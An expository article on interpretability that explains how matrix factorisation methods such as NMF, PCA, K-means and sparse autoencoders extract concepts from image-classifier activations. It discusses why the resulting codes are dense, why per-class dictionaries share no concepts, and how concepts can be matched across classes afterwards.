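# Concept discovery by matrix factorisation of neural network activations: dense concept use, missing sharing between classes, and shared dictionaries

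## What does it mean to factorise a network's activations into concepts?

Concept discovery by matrix factorisation is a family of methods for interpreting neural networks. These methods take a network's activations, the numbers it produces internally while processing a set of inputs, and rewrite them as weighted sums of a small number of learned directions. Researchers then look at the inputs with the largest weights on a given direction. If those inputs visibly share something, such as wheels or yellow paint, the researchers interpret the direction as a concept that the network uses.

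Suppose someone runs such a method on an image classifier for the class "school bus" and gets 25 concepts. Most of them carry some weight in every bus image, so the list does little to separate the concepts that matter from those that are merely present. Running it for "fire engine" gives another 25. Both lists seem to contain a wheel, but the method found each wheel separately, as a different direction, and nothing in its output connects the two. *FACE* (Bhusal, Rampazzi and colleagues, 2025) uses 25 concepts for every class it studies, as earlier work did, and notes that extracting concepts one class at a time is in line with the literature. One proposed remedy for these problems is a single set of concepts for all classes. What such a set could fix depends on what the factorisation computes.

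### From a network to a matrix

A neural network computes in layers. Each layer takes in a list of numbers, combines them using weights that the network learned in training, and passes a new list on. The numbers that come out of a layer for a given input are that layer's activations. Choose one layer and the network splits in two. Fel, Boutin and colleagues (2023), in *A Holistic Approach to Unifying Automatic Concept Extraction and Concept Importance Estimation*, write h for everything up to the chosen layer and g for everything after it, so that a classifier f becomes f(x) = g(h(x)). Here x is an image, h(x) is its activation, a vector of p numbers, and g turns that vector into a score for each class. (Some papers, *FACE* among them, swap the two letters.)

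Any layer can be factorised in principle, but most work on image classifiers uses the last one before the class scores. There g is a weighted sum plus a constant, so it is easy to work out what each concept contributes to a score. Fel and colleagues compared the successive blocks of ResNet50, a widely used image classifier, and the last block tended to do best on their measures of concept quality.

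A factorisation needs many activations, which are stacked as rows to form the activation matrix A, with n rows and p columns. There is more than one way to define a row, because convolutional networks such as ResNet50 apply the same small filters all over the image. A layer therefore outputs a grid, with a vector at each position and one entry (a "channel") per filter. Collins, Achanta and Süsstrunk (2018), in *Deep Feature Factorization For Concept Discovery*, make every grid position a row. The last grid of ResNet50 has 7 × 7 positions and 2,048 channels for an image of standard size, so a thousand images give 49,000 rows. *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero* (2021) applies the same method to DeepMind's game-playing program, whose layers keep the shape of the chessboard. Each of the 64 squares supplies a row of 256 numbers, so 10,000 inputs give 640,000 rows.

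In *CRAFT*, Fel, Picard and colleagues (2022) build the matrix from random image crops instead. They resize each crop, run it through the network and average the resulting grid into one vector, which becomes a row. This averaging, called global average pooling, discards where each channel responded and which channels responded together. For example, if a layer has one channel for "red" and one for "round", a red ball beside an empty patch of wall can produce the same two averages as a red box beside a grey ball. Averaging loses less of this information with small crops than with whole images, because each crop contains less to mix up. Schwalbe (2022), in *Concept Embedding Analysis*, a review of more than thirty methods, notes that it is hard to recover where a concept sits in an image from image-level information alone.

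Averaging is linear, so one can factorise the unpooled grid first and average the concept weights afterwards. *Invertible Concept-based Explanations for CNN Models with Non-negative Concept Activation Vectors* (Zhang, Madumal and colleagues, 2020) does this and still expresses each class score as a simple sum of concept contributions. The averaging cannot be undone if one starts from pooled activations. The *CRAFT* paper objects that unpooled factorisation yields localised concepts, with grass at the top of an image counting as a different concept from grass at the bottom. This is hard to reconcile with the method because, as Collins and colleagues point out, shuffling the rows of the flattened matrix does not change the result, so the factorisation itself has no access to position. Two kinds of grass could appear only if the network already responds differently to grass in the two places.

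### One objective, four constraints

The factorisation approximates A by a product of two smaller matrices:

A ≈ UVᵀ

V is the dictionary. It has k columns, each a concept vector of length p, and k is the rank of the factorisation. U holds the codes, one row of k weights for each activation. Written out for a single activation aᵢ, the formula is an ordinary weighted sum:

aᵢ ≈ uᵢ₁v₁ + uᵢ₂v₂ + … + uᵢₖvₖ

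A concept vector is a direction in the space of activations. People label it afterwards, and it may not match any human idea.

Fel and colleagues showed in 2023 that the main concept-extraction methods all minimise the squared reconstruction error ‖A − UVᵀ‖², which is the sum of the squared differences between corresponding entries of A and UVᵀ. The methods differ only in their constraints on U and V.

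| Method | Constraint | What one activation may use |
|---|---|---|
| K-means clustering | each row of U is all zeros except for a single 1 | exactly one concept, at a fixed strength |
| Principal component analysis (PCA) | VᵀV = I | any mixture, with positive or negative weights, of directions at right angles |
| Non-negative matrix factorisation (NMF) | U ≥ 0 and V ≥ 0 | any mixture, but only by adding |
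| Sparse autoencoder | U = ψ(A), ‖U‖₀ ≤ K | a mixture of a few concepts, which a small network ψ picks out |

K-means replaces each activation by the centre of the nearest cluster. The centre usually lies close to real activations, but each activation is assigned to only one cluster, so a bus in front of a tree has to count as bus or as tree. For a given k, no choice of U and V gives a lower error than PCA's, but PCA picks the directions along which the activations vary most. A dog's head that is present in every dog image barely varies across the class, so PCA may not pick it out. PCA's reconstructions can also contain negative entries, even when the layer never outputs a negative number.

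NMF sits between the two. An activation can combine several concepts, and the concept vectors can overlap, but concepts can only be added, not subtracted. The sparse autoencoder limits the code directly by capping ‖U‖₀, the number of non-zero weights, at K. This cap makes a very large dictionary usable. The dictionary is often overcomplete, meaning that it has more concept vectors than the activation has dimensions. The other three methods normally use a k far below both n and p.

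Fel and colleagues ran PCA, NMF and K-means on three image classifiers, using ten classes of ImageNet (the standard collection of labelled photographs) with 16,000 images per class. On ResNet50 the relative reconstruction error was 0.54 for PCA, 0.57 for NMF and 0.66 for K-means, so NMF's ban on subtraction raised the error only slightly. The sparsity scores were 0 for PCA, 0.44 for NMF and 0.95 for K-means. These scores make sense as shares of zero weights. The paper describes them as shares of non-zero weights, but that cannot be right for K-means, which has one non-zero weight per activation by construction. If they are shares of zeros, an average ResNet50 activation has non-zero weights on more than half of the NMF concepts for its class.

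The objective includes A but not g, the part of the network that produces the prediction. A reconstruction can therefore be close to the original and still change the class scores, if the small error lies in a direction to which g is sensitive. Bhusal and colleagues tested this on ResNet-34, a smaller version of ResNet50. They took images that the network classified correctly, replaced A with UVᵀ, and ran the rest of the network. With CRAFT's NMF, accuracy for the class "train" fell from 100% to 40%. This is one of the bad cases, and the paper reporting it proposes a competing method. That method adds a penalty on the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far the predicted probabilities move when the reconstruction replaces the original. Averaged over ten ImageNet classes, the penalty lowered the divergence on ResNet-34 only from 0.240 to 0.220, but on MobileNetV2 it lowered it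 from 0.400 to 0.221. Reconstructing the activations closely therefore doesn't guarantee the same predictions, and how much the predictions change depends a good deal on the network and the class.

### How NMF finds its factors

Several algorithms solve the NMF problem. The easiest to follow is the method of multiplicative updates, which Daniel Lee and Sebastian Seung published in 2000. We choose k, fill U and V with positive numbers, for instance at random, and then alternate between two steps.

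1. Hold V fixed and update the codes: U ← U ∘ (AV) / (UVᵀV)
2. Hold U fixed and update the dictionary: V ← V ∘ (AᵀU) / (VUᵀU)

The circle and the slash mean multiplication and division entry by entry. The algorithm repeats the two steps until the error stops falling.

In the first step, the fraction's numerator, AV, measures how strongly each activation lines up with each concept vector, and its denominator measures the same thing for the current reconstruction UVᵀ. The weight grows when the reconstruction falls short along a concept vector, making the ratio greater than 1, and shrinks when it overshoots.

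For example, suppose a layer with three channels produces the activation (4, 2, 0), and the two concept vectors are fixed at v₁ = (1, 1, 0) and v₂ = (1, 0, 0). Starting weights of 3 and 1 give the reconstruction (4, 3, 0), which is too large by 1 in the second channel, so the squared error is 1. The dot products of the activation with v₁ and v₂ are 6 and 4, and those of the reconstruction are 7 and 4. Each weight is multiplied by the ratio of the activation's dot product to the reconstruction's, so the first weight shrinks by a factor of 6/7, to about 2.57, and the second stays at 1. The squared error falls to about 0.51. The next update changes the weights to about 2.51 and 1.12 and lowers the error to about 0.40. Further updates move both weights towards 2, where the reconstruction is exact.

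The rule is a form of gradient descent. The gradient of half the squared error with respect to U is UVᵀV − AV. Ordinary gradient descent would subtract a small multiple of this from U, which could make a weight negative. If each weight instead has its own step size, equal to the weight divided by the matching entry of UVᵀV, the subtraction becomes the multiplication in step 1. Multiplying a positive weight by a non-negative ratio can't make it negative, so the update keeps the weights non-negative. It also means that a weight that reaches exactly zero stays there.

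Lee and Seung proved that neither step can increase the error, but this does not guarantee that the procedure reaches the smallest possible error. Finding one factor while the other is fixed is a convex problem, so any local minimum is also a global one, but finding both together is not convex. Fel and colleagues explain in *CRAFT* that alternating between the two factors leads only to a local minimum, and that the decomposition is generally not unique. A different starting point can therefore produce a different list of concepts from the same activations. To encode a later image, one keeps V fixed and solves only for the new code, which is a convex problem.

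The multiplicative rules are fast because they consist mostly of matrix products. Collins and colleagues used them to process over 6,000 images at once with k = 5, taking less than a millisecond per image. *Analyzing Representations inside Convolutional Neural Networks* (2020) uses them to factorise several layers jointly. But Bhusal and colleagues had to use a different form of gradient descent, because their extra penalty runs through the classifier and no longer yields the simple ratio.

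The usual reason for accepting NMF's non-negativity constraint, even though PCA reconstructs better, is that additive parts are easier to interpret. In a PCA code, a weight of +5 on one direction and −4 on another may nearly cancel, and then neither pattern is visible in the activation they supposedly explain. Collins and colleagues say this cancellation is why single PCA factors are hard to interpret. Under NMF, if a concept adds 3 to a channel, no other concept can subtract from it, so the channel's reconstructed value is at least 3 and one can examine each concept's contribution separately. If the reconstruction is good, a concept vector that is large in some channel also cannot have much weight in an activation where that channel is near zero, which pushes the concept vectors towards separate parts.

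A study with human participants gives some evidence for this. Zhang and colleagues showed people an image with one concept highlighted, asked them which of five concept explanations from the same class it matched, and had them name each concept in a word or two. They report that NMF's concepts were more interpretable than those from PCA or clustering. Their abstract also claims an advantage in fidelity, meaning agreement between the original network's predictions and those made from the reconstruction. But their plots show slightly higher fidelity for PCA than for NMF, and the gap widens as the number of concepts grows.

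The argument also depends on activations having no negative entries. Many convolutional networks meet this condition because they use the rectifier max(x, 0), which sets negative values to zero. Transformers, the architecture behind most current language models and many vision models, generally have layers with both positive and negative entries, so plain NMF does not apply to those layers.

### Where the methods came from

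The earliest concept vectors came from concepts chosen by a person, not from factorisation. Been Kim and colleagues introduced these concept activation vectors in 2018. To find the vector for "striped", a person collects images of stripes and a set of random images, then trains a linear classifier to tell the activations of the two sets apart. The vector is the direction perpendicular to the classifier's boundary. The drawback is that somebody has to think of the concept and find the pictures. Ghorbani, Zou and colleagues (2019) argued in *Towards Automatic Concept-based Explanations* that such methods can discover little, since they can test only what a human has already labelled.

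Their own method, ACE, does not use the labels. It takes images of one class, cuts each into segments at three resolutions (15, 50 and 80 segments per image), resizes the segments and passes them through the network. It then clusters the activations with K-means and discards segments that lie far from their cluster's centre. What remains of each cluster is a concept. Using 50 images from each of 100 ImageNet classes, ACE found some concepts that people would not have thought to list. For "basketball", the most important concept was the players' jerseys, not the ball, and the researchers found a jersey in 48 of the 50 training images they inspected.

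Earlier work on locating objects in images had already factorised activations. Deep Feature Factorization, the 2018 method of Collins and colleagues, applies NMF to the grid positions of a small set of images and reshapes each column of U into a heat map, which shows where in each image the concept is active. On photographs of a gymnast, k = 1 marked most of her body, k = 2 separated her midsection from her limbs, k = 3 separated her arms from her legs, and k = 4 added the beam. The paper cautions that the single concept found with k = 1 can just as well cover the background. The method does not depend on classes, and it found matching parts across photographs of the Taj Mahal, which is not among the labels the network had learned.

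Zhang and colleagues combined the two lines of work in 2020 in their method ICE, which replaces ACE's clustering of segments with a factorisation of the grid, fitted to one class at a time. They credit Chris Olah and colleagues with using NMF on such grids in 2018. CRAFT followed in 2022, with its pooled crops and a new way to score each concept's importance.

Methods have diversified since these early papers. *SCoCCA* (2026) still uses the dictionary-learning framework of the 2023 paper, but applies it to paired image and text activations. Others have moved to far larger dictionaries. *Beyond SAEs* (2026) evaluates dictionaries at 4, 8 and 16 times expansion on datasets that range from ImageNet, with 1,000 object classes, to one with seven facial emotions. *FACE* fits 25 concepts to each class, whereas *Into the Rabbit Hull* (2025) learns a single dictionary of 32,000 concepts for DINOv2,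 a general-purpose vision model, and then examines which of them each task uses.

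## Why does a low-rank factorisation give each image many concepts?

The rank k is the number of concept vectors in the dictionary, so a low rank means a short dictionary. An image can use any number of these vectors from 1 to k, and the number it uses is the count of non-zero weights in its row of U. With k = 25, K-means gives each activation one concept, while PCA gives practically every activation all 25.

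If anything, a short list of concepts increases the number that each image uses. Every non-negative activation matrix A has two trivial exact factorisations, which *Introduction to Nonnegative Matrix Factorization* (Gillis, 2017) uses to bound the rank that an exact NMF needs. In A = IA, where I is the identity matrix, each activation is its own concept vector, so k equals the number of activations and every code has a single non-zero weight. In A = AI, each channel is a concept vector and the code is a copy of the activation. Concept discovery uses a k far below both the number of activations and the number of channels. Thousands of different activations must then be reconstructed from perhaps 25 shared vectors, and the reconstructions can differ only in their weights. A small k doesn't force dense codes, since K-means assigns each activation to a single concept, but K-means also has the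 highest reconstruction error of the methods compared so far.

A method can also control the rank without controlling density. *Automatic Model-Order Selection for Nonnegative Matrix Factorization via Column ℓ₂,₀ Regularization* (2026) penalises the number of non-zero columns in the factors. A column of U holds one concept's weights across all activations, so setting it to zero removes that concept everywhere. The penalty reduces the number of concepts but doesn't limit how many of the remaining ones each image uses.

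### Squared error ignores the number of concepts

The objective ‖A − UVᵀ‖² does not penalise non-zero weights. Two codes that give the same reconstruction get the same score, even if one uses two concepts and the other twenty. The minimisation includes a twentieth concept even if it lowers the error by only a millionth.

Suppose V is fixed, its columns are linearly independent (no concept vector is a weighted sum of the others), and the weights can have any sign. The best code for an activation a is then

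u = (VᵀV)⁻¹Vᵀa

Each weight is a sum over the channels of the activation a, with coefficients that depend on V. It is zero only if the terms cancel exactly, which almost never happens with real activations, so a code is dense without further constraints.

We also can't swap the dense code for a sparser one that fits equally well. If two codes u and w give the same reconstruction, then Vu = Vw, so V(u − w) = 0. Because the columns of V are independent, their weighted sum is zero only if every weight is zero, so u = w. Every activation in the span of the dictionary (the set of all weighted sums of its concept vectors) therefore has exactly one code. PCA's concept vectors are always independent because they are at right angles. Those in a small NMF dictionary will usually be independent too, but this isn't guaranteed. Gillis gives an exact NMF whose five basis vectors span only four dimensions.

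With independent concept vectors, then, a sparser code with the same fit requires a different dictionary. Squared error does not help to find it. For any invertible k × k matrix R,

UVᵀ = (UR)(R⁻¹Vᵀ)

The right-hand side has new codes and new concept vectors but gives an identical reconstruction. Each new weight mixes several old ones, so UR is generally dense even if most of U was zero. If a sparse solution exists, infinitely many dense solutions have the same error. PCA narrows the choice by requiring orthogonal directions and ordering them by how much variance they explain, but neither rule favours sparse codes.

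### Four exact factorisations of one matrix

A very small example makes this concrete. Suppose there are three parts, one per channel, and three images that each contain two of them:

(1, 1, 0), (1, 0, 1), (0, 1, 1)

If the concept vectors are the three parts, (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1), each image's code equals its row, so six of the nine weights are non-zero.

The singular value decomposition (SVD), the standard calculation behind PCA, gives different concept vectors: (1, 1, 1)/√3, (1, −1, 0)/√2 and (1, 1, −2)/√6. (PCA usually subtracts the mean activation first, which this example leaves out.) The codes become

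(1.155, 0, 0.816), (1.155, 0.707, −0.408), (1.155, −0.707, −0.408)

so eight of the nine weights are non-zero. In the first image, the first concept contributes 0.667 to every channel. The third concept then adds 0.333 to each of the first two channels and takes 0.667 away from the last, which gives (1, 1, 0). The code represents a missing part by adding it and then subtracting it again.

The second and third SVD directions explain equal amounts of the matrix, so any rotation of the pair is an equally valid choice. Almost every rotation removes the one remaining zero.

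There is also a solution sparser than the parts. If the three images themselves are the concept vectors, each code has a single 1.

| Concept vectors | Non-zero weights | Allowed in NMF? |
|---|---|---|
| The three images | 3 of 9 | Yes |
| The three parts | 6 of 9 | Yes |
| The SVD directions | 8 of 9 | No |
| The SVD directions, with the tied pair rotated | Generally 9 of 9 | No |

All four factorisations have zero error. NMF excludes the SVD solutions because they contain negative entries, but it does not determine whether to use the parts or the images as concepts. Using the images gives the sparsest solution but also the least informative, since the first image is then described only as a copy of itself.

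That solution was available only because k was as large as the number of images. Gillis discusses a low-rank matrix with six data points, six channels and k = 3. In the notation used here, the activations are (0.5, 0.5, 1, 1.5, 1.5, 1) and its five cyclic shifts. Apart from scaling and reordering, exactly four sets of three non-negative concept vectors reproduce this matrix. One set consists of (0, 0, 1, 2, 2, 1) and its shifts by two and four places, and 15 of the 18 weights in its codes are non-zero. Another consists of (0.5, 0, 0.5, 1.5, 2, 1.5) and its shifts by the same amounts, and 12 of its 18 weights are non-zero. An NMF algorithm could return either set, depending on where it starts.

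Gillis's geometric picture of NMF also explains why zeros are rare. If we rescale each activation and concept vector so that its entries sum to one, each activation is a weighted average of the concept vectors. With k = 3, it therefore lies in a triangle whose corners are the concept vectors. An activation at a corner uses one concept, an activation on an edge uses two, and an activation inside uses all three. With 25 independent concept vectors, the shape has 25 corners, and an activation still uses every concept unless it lies on the boundary.

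### Where NMF's zeros come from

NMF codes do contain zeros. They appear where the sign constraint binds, which means that the fit would otherwise prefer a negative weight.

In the earlier worked example, NMF used both concept vectors, (1, 1, 0) and (1, 0, 0), for the activation (4, 2, 0). With the same vectors, the activation (2, 3, 0) has the exact code (3, −1), but NMF does not allow negative weights. The best permitted code is (2.5, 0), which gives the reconstruction (2.5, 2.5, 0) and a squared error of 0.5. The second weight is zero because increasing it would raise the first channel, which is already too high.

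The general rule comes from the first-order optimality conditions for minimising the error with non-negative weights. At the best code, no small change to a positive weight lowers the error, and no increase in a zero weight lowers it. Fel (2024), in *Sparks of Explainability Recent Advancements in Explaining Large Vision Models*, writes these conditions for network activations using a second matrix Ū, whose entries give the rate at which the error rises as each weight rises. The condition Ū ∘ U = 0 means that a weight and its entry in Ū cannot both be non-zero. In the example above, the second weight is zero and its entry in Ū is 0.5.

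A zero in an NMF code therefore means that adding the concept would not improve the fit. A concept that improves the fit only slightly still gets a small positive weight. Hoyer (2004), in *Non-negative matrix factorization with sparseness constraints*, describes the sparseness of NMF as "a side-effect rather than a goal", and notes that the user cannot control how sparse the result is. *Using Underapproximations for Sparse Nonnegative Matrix Factorization* (2009) reports that the sign constraints typically produce factors with relatively many zeros, but that some applications need sparser factors.

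The constraint binds more often when more channels are zero, because a zero channel rules out large weights on some concepts. Global average pooling removes many of these zeros, since the average over a 7 × 7 grid is zero only if the channel is zero at all 49 positions. Pooled activations should therefore have denser codes than single grid positions, other things being equal.

### How dense are NMF codes in practice?

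The 2023 comparison by Fel and colleagues covered ResNet50, EfficientNetV2 and MobileNetV2. On all three networks, PCA scored 0 for sparsity and K-means scored 0.95. The table gives NMF's sparsity score and the reconstruction error and stability of all three methods.

| Network | NMF sparsity score | Relative error: PCA / NMF / K-means | Stability score: PCA / NMF / K-means |
|---|---|---|---|
| EfficientNetV2 | 0.68 | 0.60 / 0.63 / 0.72 | 0.41 / 0.17 / 0.07 |
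| ResNet50 | 0.44 | 0.54 / 0.57 / 0.66 | 0.38 / 0.14 / 0.08 |
| MobileNetV2 | 0.64 | 0.73 / 0.75 / 0.84 | 0.43 / 0.16 / 0.04 |

The sparsity scores only make sense as the share of weights that are zero, although both the paper and Fel's thesis define sparsity as the share that are non-zero. K-means should then score 1 − 1/k, which is 0.95 when k = 20. The paper gives no k for this comparison, so 20 is an inference. *A Geometric Unification of Concept Learning with Concept Cones* (2025) does use the share-of-zeros convention, reporting sparsity as the fraction of inactive units.

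On this reading, NMF uses about 56% of its concepts for an average ResNet50 activation, 36% for MobileNetV2 and 32% for EfficientNetV2. If each class had k = 20 concepts, that is roughly 11, 7 and 6 concepts per activation. Only the ResNet50 codes are dense in the strict sense that most of their weights are non-zero, but even 6 or 7 concepts out of 20 is a lot for one activation.

Fel and colleagues call NMF "moderately sparse" and regard that as a strength, because an image that contains several things needs several concepts. For one figure they designed an autoencoder to have a sparsity similar to NMF's. Their other measures support the choice of NMF over PCA. They measured stability by extracting concepts from different subsets of the data, matching the resulting dictionaries and comparing the concept vectors. NMF's error is only 0.02 to 0.03 above PCA's, and its concepts change much less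 between subsets. K-means is more stable still, but its error is about 0.09 above NMF's on every network.

Counting non-zero weights can exaggerate density. Suppose a code has one weight of 1 and 24 weights of 0.01. All 25 are non-zero, but one concept clearly dominates. Hoyer proposed a measure that takes this into account:

sparseness(u) = (√k − ‖u‖₁/‖u‖₂) / (√k − 1)

Here ‖u‖₁ is the sum of the absolute weights and ‖u‖₂ is the square root of the sum of their squares. The index is 0 when all weights are equal in size and 1 when only one is non-zero. For the code just described it is 0.94. *SCoCCA* uses this index, together with the share of the total energy that comes from the ten largest contributors. Fel and colleagues' scores give only the number of concepts, so they can't show whether the eleven or so concepts in an average ResNet50 activation have similar weights or whether two of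 them account for most of the total.

More recent measurements also show dense codes outside NMF. *Explaining CLIP Zero-shot Predictions Through Concepts* (2026) studies CLIP, a model that places images and captions in one common space. With a concept counted as active if its score is above 0.01, images activate 490 concepts on average, but the median is 190, so some images activate far more than is typical. The paper argues that its method doesn't need sparsity because an explanation shows only the highest-ranked concepts. This is reasonable if those few concepts account for most of the prediction, but neither the count nor the ranking shows that they do.

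### Penalising extra concepts

The direct remedy is to add a cost for using concepts. One common form is

½‖A − UVᵀ‖² + λ Σ uᵢⱼ

with all entries of U and V non-negative. *Non-negative sparse coding* (2002) combined a sparseness penalty with NMF's sign constraints, with the parameter λ setting the trade-off between sparseness and accurate reconstruction.

In plain NMF, a concept gets a positive weight whenever its vector has a positive dot product with the part of the activation that the other concepts leave unexplained. With the penalty, that dot product has to exceed λ. For example, if the dictionary is the three parts from the example above and λ = 0.2, the activation (1, 0.1, 0) gets the code (0.8, 0, 0) instead of (1, 0.1, 0). The penalty removes the minor concept, but it also shrinks the main weight, so the reconstruction is worse.

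With the penalty, the method also has to fix the length of the concept vectors, which plain NMF doesn't need to do. Otherwise, halving every weight and doubling every concept vector would halve the penalty without changing UVᵀ.

Hoyer instead lets the user choose an exact value of the sparseness measure. The algorithm takes a gradient step, replaces each constrained vector with the nearest non-negative vector that has the required ‖·‖₁ and ‖·‖₂, and repeats until the fit stops improving. The user can constrain the concept vectors, the codes or both. In the codes, the constraint applies separately to each concept's weights across all the data, so it limits how many images use each concept. This lowers the average number of concepts per image, but a particular image can still use many.

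Hoyer's experiments show that the effect of sparsity depends on which factor is made sparse. On a set of poorly aligned face photographs, plain NMF learned whole-face patterns, and constraining the concept vectors to a sparseness between 0.5 and 0.75 moved them towards separate facial parts. On a better-aligned set, plain NMF already found parts. When Hoyer instead constrained the codes on that set to a sparseness of 0.8 and left the concept vectors free, the concepts became whole faces, because each concept has to cover more of the face if each face may use only a few. The same happens in the three-row example. With concept vectors of length one, the weights add up to 6 for the parts and about 4.24 for the whole images, so the penalty is lower for the whole images.

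Sparse codes do not always produce templates like these. On small patches of natural photographs, plain NMF learned round blobs, whereas NMF with the sparseness of the codes set to 0.85 learned oriented edges and lines, which are widely regarded as better features for such images. Whether a sparsity constraint helps depends on whether each data point contains only a few components. Gillis gives the example of images that record a hundred or more wavelengths per pixel, where most pixels plausibly contain only a few materials, so the constraint helps to pick the meaningful solution out of the many that fit. It is less obvious how many concepts each image in a class of photographs contains.

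Penalties help more when the dictionary is overcomplete, because an activation then has many exact codes. With the dictionary fixed at the three parts, a penalty on the image (1, 1, 0) shrinks both of its weights to 1 − λ. They reach zero together at λ = 1, so no penalty gives a usable code with fewer concepts. Adding the three whole images to the dictionary makes six concept vectors for three channels. The same image can then be coded with zero error as two parts, one whole image, or half of each. If the concept vectors have length one, the weights in these codes sum to 2, 1.41 and 1.71 respectively. A small penalty now selects the one-concept code and adds almost no reconstruction error, and the parts remain in the dictionary for other activations.

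Comparisons on real networks fit this argument. *Archetypal SAE* (Fel, Lubana and colleagues, 2025) plots reconstruction error against the number of non-zero weights for four vision models. With the same number of non-zero weights, sparse autoencoders had lower error than convex NMF and semi-NMF, two variants of NMF that can handle negative activations. *Interpreting the Linear Structure of Vision-language Model Embedding Spaces* (Papadimitriou, Su and colleagues, 2025) reports the same advantage over semi-NMF on 600,000 embeddings from each of four vision-language models. Neither result isolates the effect of overcompleteness, because the methods also compute their codes differently.

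Sparser codes can also lose information that people care about. *A Geometric Unification of Concept Learning with Concept Cones* compared learned dictionaries with the concepts of concept bottleneck models, which are trained to predict human-chosen concepts before predicting a class. Codes with more active units covered and predicted those concepts better, but sparser codes had better geometric alignment with individual concepts.

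Strictly limiting the number of concepts in each code also does not guarantee a short list for each image. *Into the Rabbit Hull* allows an average of 8 active concepts per token, out of 32,000 in a 768-dimensional space. But DINOv2 splits an image into 261 tokens, so a single image could use about 2,000 different concepts. Similarly, when each row of A in NMF is a grid position, an image's list combines the concepts from all 49 of its rows. The paper also concludes that DINOv2's representations are "partly dense", even though its method imposed sparse codes.

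## Why do classes end up with separate concepts?

ICE and CRAFT fit a new dictionary for every class, so the concept lists for two classes never have entries in common. This makes the lists hard to compare.

### One class at a time

Zhang and colleagues explain a class with ICE by applying NMF to the grid positions of that class's training images, with between 5 and 50 concepts. Because they use the network's last feature map, a concept's importance is the dot product of its vector with the output weights for the class, and it is the same for every image. To show what a concept looks like, they pick the images with the highest average weight on it and highlight the positions where the weight is more than half of its range. They repeated the procedure for all 1,000 ImageNet classes and for 200 bird species.

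CRAFT follows a similar loop:

1. Collect the images that the network assigns to the class, whatever their true labels.
2. Build A from the pooled activations of random crops and factorise it with NMF.
3. Score each concept by how much the class score varies when its weights are randomly scaled down.
4. Show the crops with the largest weights on each concept, and a heat map of where the concept occurs in a given image.

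Step 1 uses predictions because Fel and colleagues want to explain the network, including its mistakes. In one example, ResNet50 classified a photograph of a man on the moon as a shovel. The two most influential concepts were "dirt" and "ski pants". People often wear ski pants when they shovel snow from a driveway.

CRAFT also has a recursive step for concepts that are hard to interpret. It takes the 10% of crops with the largest weights on the concept and factorises their activations at an earlier layer, which splits the concept into sub-concepts. The crops still come from one class, so the sub-concepts belong to that class too.

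For "chain saw", CRAFT found the engine, the blade, a human head, vegetation, jeans and a tree trunk. Only the first two are particular to chain saws. CRAFT could easily find vegetation again for "lawn mower", but as a new vector with no link to the first. *Cluster Paths* (2025) points out that CRAFT's concept numbers rank concepts by importance within a class, so they can't be used to match concepts across classes.

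Over all classes, the loop minimises

Σ_c ‖A_c − U_c V_cᵀ‖²

where A_c holds the activations for class c. No term involves two classes. The result is the same as having one huge dictionary, made by putting all the V_c side by side, and forcing every image to have zero weight on the concepts of every class but its own. The lack of sharing is therefore an assumption of the method and tells us nothing about whether the network shares features between classes.

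With 25 concepts for each of 1,000 classes, the combined dictionary has 25,000 vectors. The last features of ResNet-34 have 512 dimensions, so the dictionary has about 49 vectors per dimension, and at least 24,488 of the vectors are weighted sums of the others. The dictionary in *Into the Rabbit Hull*, which is overcomplete by design, has about 42 per dimension. In *Naming the Concepts Classifiers Rely On*, Akash, Bhusal and colleagues (2026) used 25 concepts for each of 500 classes on ResNet-34, which gives 12,500 vectors.

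### Human studies within a class

The human studies of these methods mostly tested whether people could tell apart the concepts of a single class. The table gives the accuracy of the 157 participants in the ICE matching test, where guessing among the five options would be 20% accurate.

| Network and dataset | NMF | Clustering | PCA |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet50, ImageNet | 74.4% | 66.3% | 37.8% |
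| Inception-V3, ImageNet | 62.6% | 44.8% | 40.0% |
| ResNet50, birds | 81.1% | 78.6% | 57.0% |

NMF clearly beat PCA each time, but its advantage over clustering was statistically significant only on Inception-V3. Zhang and colleagues conclude that NMF's concepts are at least as interpretable as those from clustering, a weaker claim than the one in their abstract.

To test CRAFT, Fel and colleagues showed people images with the network's predictions and an explanation, then asked them to predict its output on new images. They divided each group's accuracy by that of people who had seen no explanations. CRAFT scored 1.53 on telling huskies from wolves, where the task was to spot a bias in the network, and 1.15 on classifying leaves. The best heat-map methods scored 1.34 and 1.13 on these tasks. On kit foxes against red foxes, chosen as a hard failure case, CRAFT scored 0.87 and no method beat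 the no-explanation baseline. So CRAFT can help people predict a network's choice between two classes, but it didn't help in the hardest case.

They also tested the recursive step. Participants saw five crops from one class, one of which came from a different concept. Non-experts found the odd one out 61% of the time for the original concepts and 67% for sub-concepts. Experts improved from 70% to 75%, which was not statistically significant. When asked whether a sub-concept or its parent fitted a crop better, both groups chose the sub-concept about three times out of four.

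### Matching the concepts afterwards

We could fit the classes separately and then look for the same concepts in different dictionaries. The usual measure is the cosine similarity of two concept vectors, v·w / (‖v‖‖w‖), which is 1 when they point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles. The Hungarian algorithm then finds the one-to-one pairing with the highest total similarity. *On the Relation Between Autoencoders and Non-negative Matrix Factorization* (2024) also uses it for dictionaries of unequal size, pairing every vector in the smaller one and leaving some in the larger one unpaired. *DUNE* (2026) lowers the similarity score when vectors have no counterpart.

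Suppose two bus concepts have these similarities to two fire engine concepts:

| | Fire engine A | Fire engine B |
|---|---|---|
| Bus 1 | 0.90 | 0.80 |
| Bus 2 | 0.85 | 0.30 |

Matching the most similar pair first puts Bus 1 with A and leaves Bus 2 with B, for a total similarity of 1.20. The Hungarian algorithm maximises the total, so it pairs Bus 1 with B and Bus 2 with A, for a total of 1.65, even though this excludes the best single match. When the dictionaries are the same size, it also gives every concept a partner, even if the other class has no similar concept.

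Researchers mostly use matching to check whether repeated runs of one method produce the same dictionary, and the results seem fairly robust to the choice of matching procedure. *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (2026) matches each sparse-autoencoder vector to its most similar counterpart, allowing several vectors to share one. Switching to Hungarian matching, which is one-to-one, gave nearly the same matched sets, with an overlap of 0.978. *Beyond SAEs* compared matching on vectors with matching on responses to 50,000 images, and both ranked the methods in the same order. But runs on the same data should produce roughly the same concepts, whereas dictionaries for different classes may not.

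Near-duplicate vectors are one problem for one-to-one pairing. If the bus dictionary has two slightly different wheel vectors and the fire engine dictionary has one, one of the bus wheels has to go unmatched or be paired with something else. *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (2026) avoids such arbitrary choices by counting a pair only if its similarity exceeds 0.7 and neither vector has any other partner above 0.7. This makes the remaining matches more trustworthy, but in our example it would discard the wheel altogether.

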